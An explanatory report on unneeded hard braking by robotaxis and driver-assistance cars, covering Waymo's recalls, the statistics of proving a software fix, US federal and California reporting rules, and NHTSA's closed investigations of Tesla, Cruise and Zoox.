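After one event, a company needs to know how often the same thing happens. In October 2025 Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses, which led them to the fault behind the September event. In the Cruise investigation, the company identified 2,759 reports about how its cars behaved around pedestrians or after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one.

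To investigate the Austin braking, engineers could search for every pass within 15 metres of a parked police vehicle. If the software saves no list of objects, they can run a separate detector over the stored video. They also need the passes without hard braking, because a company that keeps only clips of hard braking might find 12 cases beside police cars but couldn't tell whether they came from 600 passes or 60,000.

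At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews events and can restrict driving or approve an urgent fix, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. Its filings, including NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones, give these dates:

| Problem | Earliest event listed | First response listed | Recall decision |
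|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Urgent fix approved 30 October | 2 December |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Driving restricted the same day | 24 April |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Committee review from 20 April, then restrictions | 8 June |

Restricting where cars drive is quicker than changing software, but it works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. Waymo first dealt with construction zones partly by improving how its cars responded to planned closures, but on 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

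On 5 November three Waymos drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The state wants proof that the correction works before it lifts the ban. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed a new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

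Koopman had already argued in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for all three problems and that more incidents followed. He also asked whether a move to end-to-end learning was making the company's faults harder to fix, which is a reasonable question, but he offered no evidence on it.

Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant update, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, a testing company, had audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to drive. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows a sound procedure, but not that a particular fix works.

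### Correcting a learned policy

If engineers find that a network brakes for flashing police lights no matter where the police car is stopped, they can change its training examples, change its training goals, or add a rule outside the network.

Operators might retrain the network on new clips of drivers who pass police cars in parking lots without slowing. For example, if drivers slow down in 900 of 1,000 existing clips with flashing lights, adding 4,000 clips in which they don't cuts that share from 90% to 18%. The network will learn the exception if it can distinguish a police car behind a curb from one in the lane. Otherwise, it may learn that flashing lights rarely matter and fail to yield to an officer in the road. Retraining also adjusts weights that the network uses in other scenes, so its behaviour may change even where there are no police.

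Changing the goals has a broader effect. Some developers train a network by scoring its driving. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for braking hard, the network scores best by braking hard whenever the chance of a collision is above 1%. Raising the braking penalty to 50 points moves that threshold to 5%. The car will then brake hard less often for parked police cars, but it will also no longer brake hard for a child who has a 3% chance of running into the road.

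An added rule is easier to read and test. For example, it could limit braking to 1.5 m/s² for any stationary vehicle more than 3 metres from the lane. But the rule depends on accurate positions, and it would delay the response to a police car that had just begun to pull out.

Rules can also go wrong when the software around them changes, as in the case behind Waymo's school-bus recall. Waymo had built in features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The features had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

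It is unclear how well the fix worked. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at this. But the Austin school district reported another citation after the fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. The Straits Times reported that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March.

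The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the inquiry came nearly a year after that. If equal numbers of incidents had happened before and after the replacement, the monthly rate would have fallen to about a sixth. The later incidents show that Waymo had not eliminated the problem, but they may have had other causes.

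Any correction for unneeded braking near police has to avoid the opposite error of not braking when needed, which has already happened. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a crash at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car obeyed a signal to stop, then moved forward into a collision after crossing traffic hid the officer.

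### How many clean passes prove a fix

Engineers would first replay the original event with the corrected software. If the car brakes in 3 of 200 replays instead of 124, they have probably fixed the problem in that scene. They still have to show that the cars brake this way less often on the road.

Suppose that before the fix, cars braked unnecessarily once in every 500 passes of parked police vehicles. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of *n* passes in a row without such a braking is

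(1 − 1/500)ⁿ

If the rate were one event in 500 passes, the chance of seeing no events would fall to 5% at about 1,500 passes. So after 1,500 passes without an event, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 500. The number of event-free passes needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate the company wants to rule out, which here is 3 ÷ (1/500) = 1,500.

That would show only that the rate had fallen, perhaps slightly. To show that it had fallen at least tenfold, to below one in 5,000, the company needs 15,000 passes without an event, or about 23,700 with one event.

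The company could also cut the event rate tenfold and still fail the test. At a true rate of one in 5,000, it should expect three events in 15,000 passes and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of seeing none, the true rate must be no higher than about one in 67,000.

The time needed depends on fleet size. If each taxi passes five parked police vehicles a day, 15 taxis need 200 days to make 15,000 passes, while 200 taxis need 15 days. A company with a small fleet would probably update its software before finishing, and would then have to restart the count unless it could show that the new version behaved the same way.

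The calculation also assumes that the passes are independent and typical of the fleet's driving. Fifty taxis passing the same patrol car in one afternoon provide much less information than fifty passes on different streets. The starting rate may be uncertain too. If "one in 500" comes from a single braking event in 500 passes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 90 to one in 20,000.

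The company must separately test whether the cars still brake when they should. To show with 95% confidence that they fail to brake in fewer than one in 100 encounters that require it, the company needs 300 such encounters without a failure. If the cars need to brake hard for 2% of the police vehicles they pass, collecting 300 encounters again takes 15,000 passes. Engineers can stage some of these encounters on a test track.

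### Why simulated passes don't count the same

A simulator can produce 15,000 passes overnight, but they are weaker evidence than 15,000 passes on the road. As with any replay, repeated passes on one street show little about how the vehicle behaves on others. Varying the scenes helps, but the developers choose the variations, so they may leave out whatever triggers the braking.

The simulator may also fail to reproduce the cause. If it reproduces only 40% of the brakings that would happen on real roads, 1,500 clean simulated passes rule out a simulated rate of one in 500, or a real rate of one in 200. The company would need 3,750 clean simulated passes to rule out a real rate of one in 500. If lens flare is the cause and the simulator doesn't reproduce it, no number of clean passes can rule out that rate.

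To estimate that 40%, engineers have to compare simulated braking events with real ones, which are rare. They would also have to use the old software for the comparison, and the figure may be different for the new version. If they used the simulated scenes to develop the fix, good results on the same scenes are even weaker evidence, so they should reserve some scenes for the final test.

Simulation is most useful for rejecting a bad fix before it reaches the road. A company can then release the corrected software to a few cars and watch for both unneeded braking and failures to yield before updating the rest. Waymo released its school-bus fix in stages over 12 days.

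## Which braking incidents regulators hear about

US federal rules don't require a robotaxi's operator to report that it braked hard beside a parked police car without a collision. California adopted a rule in April 2026 that requires such reports, but only for cars a company is still testing. Otherwise, regulators depend on complaints, news stories and videos, which is how they learned of the braking in Austin.

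### The federal order covers only crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, six days before Tesla opened its Austin service.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) quotes the order's definition of a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The Austin taxi was not involved in an impact, so Tesla had no crash to report. The definition also seems to exclude some injuries. If a passenger hurts her neck when a taxi brakes without an impact, she could go to hospital without the event counting as a crash.

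But the definition also covers a car whose braking contributed to another vehicle's impact, or is alleged to have done so. If the driver behind a braking taxi swerves into a parked van, the taxi's operator may have to report the crash even though the taxi is undamaged.

The automation must also have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Suppose a Level 2 system brakes for a police car, the driver switches it off, and another car rear-ends hers 12 seconds later. The order still covers the crash, provided it is serious enough.

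What the company must report, and how soon, depends on the damage and on the type of automation. For a car that brakes and is then hit from behind, the deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash:

| Result of the braking | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| No impact | No report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, nobody taken to hospital | No report | No report |
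| Damage above $1,000, nobody taken to hospital | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| An airbag fires, or somebody goes to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |

For both types, a report is also due within five days if a crash kills someone or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The second row is a weakness if the aim is to find unneeded braking. A light collision from behind is a likely result of such braking, but the order doesn't require the operator to report it when the automated car is struck. If the automated car hit the other vehicle, its operator would have to report even a $500 dent. NHTSA says it set these limits to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. That makes sense for a taxi waiting at a red light, but a taxi that has just braked for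 no reason may also be stationary when the car behind hits it.

The gap may be small in practice. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, told NHTSA that even a minor collision can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car with automated-driving sensors. The gap is much larger for Level 2 cars, because damage to the car doesn't trigger a report, however severe it is. If an owner's Tesla brakes for a police car while using FSD and a van hits it from behind, crumpling the boot, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash unless an airbag fires or somebody goes to hospital.

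### The dispute over renewing the order

A federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information like this, and without it nobody has to respond. The OMB last approved the order's reporting requirements in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked it to reinstate them, as amended, for another three years. NHTSA had received fourteen comments on the plan. Most supported the order but asked for changes, and the agency made none.

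Some commenters wanted companies to report more than crashes. NHTSA replied that reporting near misses, or automatic interventions that prevented an impact, would add to companies' work. It said it also uses owners' complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate, and that manufacturers must already report safety defects. The duty to report defects is of limited use when braking is unexplained, because a company must first conclude that its car has a defect.

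NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours of work, shared between an engineer, managers and a lawyer. At that rate, a company whose fleet brakes hard 1,000 times a month would need 2,000 hours a month to report every case. But most of that work goes into describing a crash, and a car could automatically log a short record of the time, place and deceleration. The workload is therefore a stronger reason not to require full reports of every hard braking than not to require any reports.

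The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to renewing the order in its current form and wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, exclude crashes with only minor damage and cut the 30-second window to 5 seconds. By its figures, Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, and companies must review every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. It also complained that the data can't be used for fair comparisons because they don't include the number of vehicles or the miles driven.

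The alliance is right about comparisons, and NHTSA agrees that the order isn't designed for them. Its case for dropping Level 2 is weaker. Owners could still complain to NHTSA, as the alliance points out, but they may not know whether the software or a separate emergency-braking system stopped the car. A driver who is following too closely will usually hit a braking car within a few seconds, so either time window would include most such crashes. The longer window matters when a person takes over and the crash comes later. NHTSA kept it to allow for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the automation is on.

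Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supported the renewal but objected that a company has to report a crash only after it receives "notice" of it. It cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from NTSB investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. Consumer Reports wanted any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes.

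NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source and in any form. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a company can still choose not to look for it. The problem is probably smaller for robotaxis, because their operators watch their fleets closely.

The alliance argued that a reporting system of this size should go through formal rulemaking. NHTSA plans to write the order into regulations, which would give everyone another chance to comment.

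### California's definition of hard braking

California's rules, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, do cover braking without a crash. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a report when all of these are true:

- The automated driving system was driving, on a public road with a posted limit of 35 mph or more.
- The car braked at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second.
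- The braking cut its speed by at least 3 m/s, or about 7 mph.

Braking at just over 5 m/s² for half a second slows a car by only about 2.5 m/s, so the car has to brake at that rate for about 0.6 seconds to qualify. In the earlier hypothetical example, the car brakes from 35 to 5 mph at 5.4 m/s², which takes 2.5 seconds and slows it by 13.4 m/s. A company testing in California would have to report that braking, no matter how far away the car behind was.

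The same slowdown at a steady 4.5 m/s² would not qualify, though it would still surprise the driver behind. No braking on a street with a 25 or 30 mph limit would qualify either. These rules exclude a lot of ordinary city driving, but also many streets where a robotaxi is likely to pass a parked police car.

For each event, the company must report the date and time, the car's identification number and where the braking began. It must also report the speed lost and the highest deceleration, averaged over half a second. The most useful entry for a diagnosis is the type of object that the system "perceived to trigger the braking action". The rule's examples are another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object and "no recognized object". The company must also report the distance to the object and how fast the gap was closing.

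A report of the hypothetical braking might therefore list "another vehicle", 20 metres away, closing at 15.6 m/s. The DMV could not tell from this that the vehicle was a police car, that it was parked off the road or that its lights were flashing. The form has no question about how close the following traffic was or whether the braking was needed, so a stop for a car pulling out of a driveway could look much the same.

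The object entry is harder to trust for end-to-end software, whose braking may not depend on its object list. Two companies whose cars behave the same way might fill in the form differently. One might enter "another vehicle" because a police car was nearby, and the other might enter "no recognized object" because its engineers couldn't identify a trigger.

The DMV can still use the entries together to estimate how often a company's cars brake hard without a recognised object, because companies must also report their test mileage. If a company reports 12 such events in 300,000 miles, the rate is one in 25,000 miles. But the mileage includes slower streets. If all 12 events but only a third of the miles were on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, the rate on those roads was one in about 8,300 miles.

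The reports are monthly and due by the thirtieth day of the following month, so the DMV may not learn of a braking incident that happened on 1 September until 30 October. The requirement starts 120 days after the regulations take effect. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow in stages. If the 120 days ran from the date of adoption, braking reports became compulsory on 26 August 2026.

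### Test cars report, taxis in service don't

A company that wants to run a commercial robotaxi service in California first needs testing permits and then a deployment permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* sets the reporting rules for deployed vehicles, and they do not include hard braking:

| Event | During testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Monthly | No report |
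| Driverless car stuck in a traffic lane | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Person takes over after a system failure | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crash | Federal deadlines | Federal deadlines |

Deployed cars probably do most of the automated driving in the state. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts all companies' test driving at just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which the overview describes as the only company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. So a company has to report hard braking only while it has few cars on the road. If an update makes a deployed fleet brake for police cars, the braking reports won't reveal it unless the company's test cars do the same.

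The other reports wouldn't cover this kind of braking either. A car counts as immobilised only if it can't continue and somebody has to drive it away or retrieve it, whereas the Austin taxi drove on. A system failure report is due only if a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably and a person takes over because of it.

Companies used to report disengagements, in which a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the department dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The change probably improves the reporting of unneeded braking, because reports now depend on measured deceleration rather than on a test driver's decision to intervene. But if a test driver presses the accelerator early enough to prevent a hard stop, the event may now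 go unreported.

The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The automated vehicles may have braked needlessly, or the drivers behind may have been following too closely or not paying attention. With reports of hard braking that didn't end in a crash, the DMV can start to tell these explanations apart.

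### What California can ask for afterwards

The California DMV can also ask about a single event, whether the car is in testing or in service. Under its rules for deployed cars, it can send the company a formal notice based on a credible report from the public or a post on a "publicly accessible" platform. In the notice, it can request video, the software version, the factors that led to the incident, every other incident of the same type, and any steps the company has taken to prevent more. A company that doesn't respond can lose its permit.

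This would have been useful after an event like the one in Austin, where an online video could have led the DMV to request the cause of the braking and a search of the fleet. But the DMV can get only what the company has kept. The rules require companies to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and preserve it for three years. They don't require this for hard braking without a collision, so the sensor data could be gone by the time the DMV asks, even if a monthly report prompted the request.

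Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an automated car apparently break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. An officer in a parked patrol car would have a good view of a taxi braking beside it, but the notice must allege a violation. The rules set no specific penalty, according to the Assembly paper.

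### Complaints, videos and injury records

Online video and the city's dashboard drew attention to the braking in Austin within days, sooner than a monthly report would have. California's DMV also relied on social media and news reports to learn about robotaxis stuck in traffic until it required companies to report these incidents.

These routes depend on luck. Niedermeyer happened to be filming, and many people would not think to report a taxi that slowed sharply and drove on. Complaints to NHTSA are a better source for cars that people own, because an owner knows the car's usual behaviour and may experience the same braking many times, while a robotaxi rider may be in a particular car only once. An empty taxi may draw no complaint unless another driver has to brake behind it.

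Videos also don't show how often this braking happens. Ten clips of a company's taxis braking near police could mean that its software is worse than a competitor's, or that more people film its cars. The clips are good evidence that something happened and a reason to ask for the vehicle's log.

Workplace injury records are another source, because braking can hurt an employee without damaging anything. TechCrunch reported in 2026 that test drivers for Waymo and Zoox had suffered at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, some of them when cars braked for no clear reason. The records include only employees who were hurt badly enough to report it, and companies stop producing them as they remove test drivers. Still, they show that unneeded braking can injure people even when no one is following the car.

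### Rules in Europe and Britain

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, wants the five-second window used in UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems. The alliance describes the regulation as the European Union's standard. It requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the vehicle "as soon as practical" about any "safety-critical occurrence" it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

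That wording covers a narrower time window than the US order but may cover more events, because an "occurrence" might not have to be a crash. Like the US order, it depends on the manufacturer becoming aware of the event, so Consumer Reports' objection applies here too.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for official inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to learn how to prevent such incidents, not to decide who was to blame. An inspector could in principle establish a cause independently of the company, something none of the US reporting rules is designed to do. The British government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

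### What companies can keep confidential

Even when a company reports a braking event to a regulator, the public may learn little about it. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three entries: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA keeps these confidential until its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified. It also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

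Suppose a van hits a robotaxi that has braked for a parked police car. Without the narrative, a reader of the public file could learn the month, the type of road, the damage and what the taxi was doing just before the crash, but the file probably wouldn't mention the police car. Without the software version, the reader couldn't tell whether similar crashes stopped after an update. And because the day is missing, it would be hard to match the report to a bystander's video.

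Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets, but argues that companies should rarely be able to hide how a crash on a public road happened. That seems right for most of a narrative. Anyone on the pavement could have seen a taxi stop beside a police car and a van hit the taxi. A company has a better claim to secrecy for sentences that describe how its software triggered the braking, and it could redact only those.

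Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld, and they became public only in 2026. They help outsiders study crashes but not the braking on East Oltorf Street, which never required a crash report. The information Tesla gave NHTSA about its Austin service remains confidential.

NHTSA can't pass confidential entries to state governments either. California avoids this problem by requiring companies to send the DMV their full federal reports. It will keep requiring them in the same format if NHTSA withdraws its order.

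Public access to California's new braking data is less certain. Companies must give the California DMV a redacted copy of anything they consider confidential and justify each redaction. Under the DMV's rules, that copy "may be subject to disclosure" through the state's public records law, but the section on braking reports doesn't require the DMV to publish them. A researcher who wants to know how often test cars brake for "no recognized object" may therefore have to request the records, and may receive them with that information blacked out.

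## What closed US investigations of sudden braking established

NHTSA has closed investigations into sudden braking by Tesla, Cruise and Zoox vehicles. Cruise and Zoox recalled their software and described the situations in which it had braked wrongly. The Tesla case covered far more vehicles but ended without a recall or a stated cause. NHTSA closed all three partly because the braking, or the reports of it, had become less common.

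### How a defect case moves forward

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation has more than 90 staff and receives over 6,000 public complaints in an average month, according to the agency's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). In 2019 the office opened 37 investigations and handled 966 recalls, so most recalls don't follow a formal investigation.

NHTSA staff decide what to investigate by ranking each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone, how easily a driver would notice it and how often it happens. The agency's generic example has five levels of frequency. A hazard that could kill or severely injure people without warning is rated yellow at the lowest level and red at the other four. A hazard that causes only minor injuries is rated green at every level except the highest, where it is yellow.

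Unneeded braking could rank at either end. It ranks low if investigators consider only the sore necks of people in the car, but much higher if they consider a motorcyclist close behind. (NHTSA uses separate rankings for particular hazards, so the generic one is only a rough guide.)

A formal case can go through these stages:

1. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter asking for technical details and similar incidents.
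2. If investigators need more information or testing, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis. They may then question other manufacturers or use NHTSA's test centre, though they can also do this earlier.
3. If there is enough evidence of a safety defect and the manufacturer hasn't acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall.
4. If the manufacturer still doesn't act, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall.

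Most cases end before the last stage because the manufacturer files a recall report or NHTSA finds too little evidence. Legally, a safety defect is one that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA therefore has to assess the risk, but it doesn't have to establish why the software behaved as it did. The recall form has a field for the cause, which companies sometimes leave blank.

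NHTSA can open an investigation after a single event. It began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses after a media report of one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It opened another investigation five days after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California.

Upgrading an investigation takes more evidence. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect that glare or something in the air had degraded the cameras' view, or warned the driver too late. Tesla's own analysis suggested that its remedy, a later software update, might have made a difference in only three of the nine. NHTSA also suspected that it had missed other crashes because of gaps in Tesla's data.

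None of the three braking cases got past a preliminary evaluation. An old set of NHTSA slides gives a target of four months for that stage and 12 months for an engineering analysis. The Zoox case took almost 11 months, the Cruise case 20 months and the Tesla case 52 months.

### Tesla, 2022 to 2026

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners had complained that the cars braked for no reason while Autopilot, FSD or Tesla's adaptive cruise control was on. By the time NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, it had counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. Nearly all came from Tesla's records, and none was a crash.

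The closing document also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but doesn't specify exactly what this count covers. If those cars accounted for all the incidents, they averaged about seven each, which might mean that the braking depended on particular routes or on something about those cars.

A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. That could be anything from mild braking to an emergency stop:

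- 10 mph in three seconds is 1.5 m/s².
- 15 mph in two seconds is 3.4 m/s².
- 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s².

The middle case would fall below California's threshold for a hard-braking report.

NHTSA concluded that the braking hadn't reduced the distance to following cars enough to cause a collision. This is plausible at highway speeds. If both drivers brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. For a drop of 15 mph (6.7 m/s) and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is

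6.7 × 1.5 ≈ 10 metres

At 65 mph a car covers 10 metres in about a third of a second, and most drivers leave a bigger gap. In the invented example of a taxi that slows from 35 to 5 mph, the driver behind needs a 1.3-second gap. The low risk in the highway cases is therefore poor evidence that near-stops on a city street are safe. Tesla owners also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi.

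The document reports that many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The cameras may therefore have mistaken shadows for obstacles. Some of Tesla's data also "aligned with" the company's move in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar can help to confirm whether something solid is ahead, so its removal is a plausible cause. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, because Tesla may have changed other parts of the software too. Better tests would be to compare cars with and without radar on the same roads, or replay the events with the shadows edited out, but the document reports neither.

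NHTSA distinguished the problem from automatic emergency braking, which sounds a warning and works even when the driver-assistance software is off. The owners complained about braking that happened only when that software was on.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at the braking. By 2024 few incidents were being reported, with 45 that year, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but reports can fall even if the braking doesn't become less frequent. NHTSA noted that complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news stories and the opening of its own investigation. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints, of which the agency had 314 when it opened the case and received 868 afterward. Owners may also have sold their cars, or become so used to the braking that they stopped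 reporting it.

NHTSA closed the case because of this decline and what it called a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that the closure did not rule out a safety defect. Neither the closure nor the 25,900 incidents prove whether Tesla's software was defective.

### Cruise, 2022 to 2024

NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation in December 2022 after three crashes. In each, a robotaxi with a safety driver on board braked hard as another road user came up quickly from behind, and the other road user hit it. The investigation also covered robotaxis that got stuck in the road, but NHTSA found no crashes or injuries from those.

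NHTSA collected data from Cruise and five other operators. It analysed 7,632 cases in which Cruise's software commanded hard braking, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist.

The 7,632 figure counts every braking event above certain thresholds "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so it includes necessary stops as well as phantom braking. NHTSA's closing document doesn't give the number of unneeded events, so the figure can't be used to work out how dangerous unneeded braking is. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760, but if only 5% of the events were unneeded and all ten crashes came from those, the rate would be one in 38.

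In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three ways in which the software could brake unexpectedly:

- It wrongly predicted where a vehicle or cyclist close behind would go.
- Its sensors became less precise because the other road user was so close.
- It reacted wrongly to an apparent danger ahead that had nothing to do with the road user behind.

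The first two are fairly specific, and engineers could look for each in a log. The third doesn't explain why the software detected a danger, so it describes little more than unneeded braking with somebody behind. It is also the closest of the three to what happened in Austin, where no account mentions a vehicle approaching the taxi quickly from behind.

Neither Cruise nor the regulator published a breakdown of which mechanism caused each crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported".

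Cruise did not agree that it needed a recall. It had given NHTSA data that it said showed its vehicles braked unexpectedly far less often than human drivers. NHTSA asked for the recall in July 2024 so that it could close the case, and Cruise filed one to resolve the matter. They still disagreed about the crashes, with Cruise counting eight that might be related and NHTSA counting ten.

Cruise said that updates to its perception, prediction and planning software had greatly reduced the braking. It presented supporting data to NHTSA in February 2024, when its cars had been off the road for four months. The data must therefore have come from earlier driving or from simulation. The public documents don't include the rates or the method, so readers can't judge from them how convincing the data were.

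### Zoox, 2024 to 2025

NHTSA investigated Zoox after two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. Zoox later described the crashes in its recall filing. In Las Vegas, a Zoox braked too hard for a cyclist beside it just as a motorcyclist behind it accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind a Zoox and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. In both crashes, the motorcyclist hit the back of the Zoox.

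The filing is more specific than Cruise's. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the first fault could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green, and the second when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached quickly from behind. Engineers can recreate both situations on a test track or in a simulator and check whether the new software still brakes. The descriptions don't explain why the earlier software misjudged the cyclist or the motorcyclist.

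NHTSA found that hard braking by Zoox's 258 vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused an injury. Zoox had reported three of the four under the federal crash-reporting order. The other was not reportable, so the mandatory reports alone would not have included it, but NHTSA had also asked for data on all hard braking commanded by the software. Zoox's chronology describes only two of the four, so outsiders can't check whether the two faults explain the other two collisions.

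Zoox introduced temporary measures the day after each crash and finished updating its software in November 2024. It told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred since 28 April. However, the temporary measures stayed in place until July for the test vehicles and November for the driverless ones, so the software was tested alone for a much shorter period. In a fleet this small, a rare fault could also persist for months without being seen.

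Like Cruise, Zoox disputed that its software had a defect. It argued that the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight, but filed a recall in March 2025 in light of NHTSA's position.

### How the three cases compare

| | Tesla | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 1,194 | 258 |
| Events counted | About 25,900 reports of unexpected braking | 7,632 hard brakings, needed or not | 4 collisions |
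| Crashes | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Who supplied the data | Tesla and owners | Cruise, plus five other operators for comparison | Zoox |
| Mechanism named | No | Three, not matched to crashes | Two, each matched to one crash |
| Recall | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for closing | Fewer reports and low hazard | Recall and fewer hard brakings | Recall and no repeats |

The companies supplied most of the evidence in all three cases. NHTSA had a large independent source only in the Tesla case, where owners filed complaints, but those complaints were a poor measure of how often the cars braked. None of the closing documents mentions a replay or a test by NHTSA itself.

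The two companies that named mechanisms had far fewer vehicles and events, and people had been hurt. They also described the faults in terms of what the software predicted, so their engineers may have been able to read those predictions in the logs. That would probably be harder with end-to-end software.

NHTSA made no formal finding of a defect in any of the three cases. In the Cruise and Zoox documents, it reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed. The recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than an investigation closed without a recall, but both companies disputed that they were required to file them.

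### How the safety board works

The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It can't order a recall, but companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). It takes on few cases. Its list *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, has two completed cases, the Tempe crash and a 2017 crash involving a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. In the shuttle case, the board examined the software, how the operator ran the service, and how the test had won approval.

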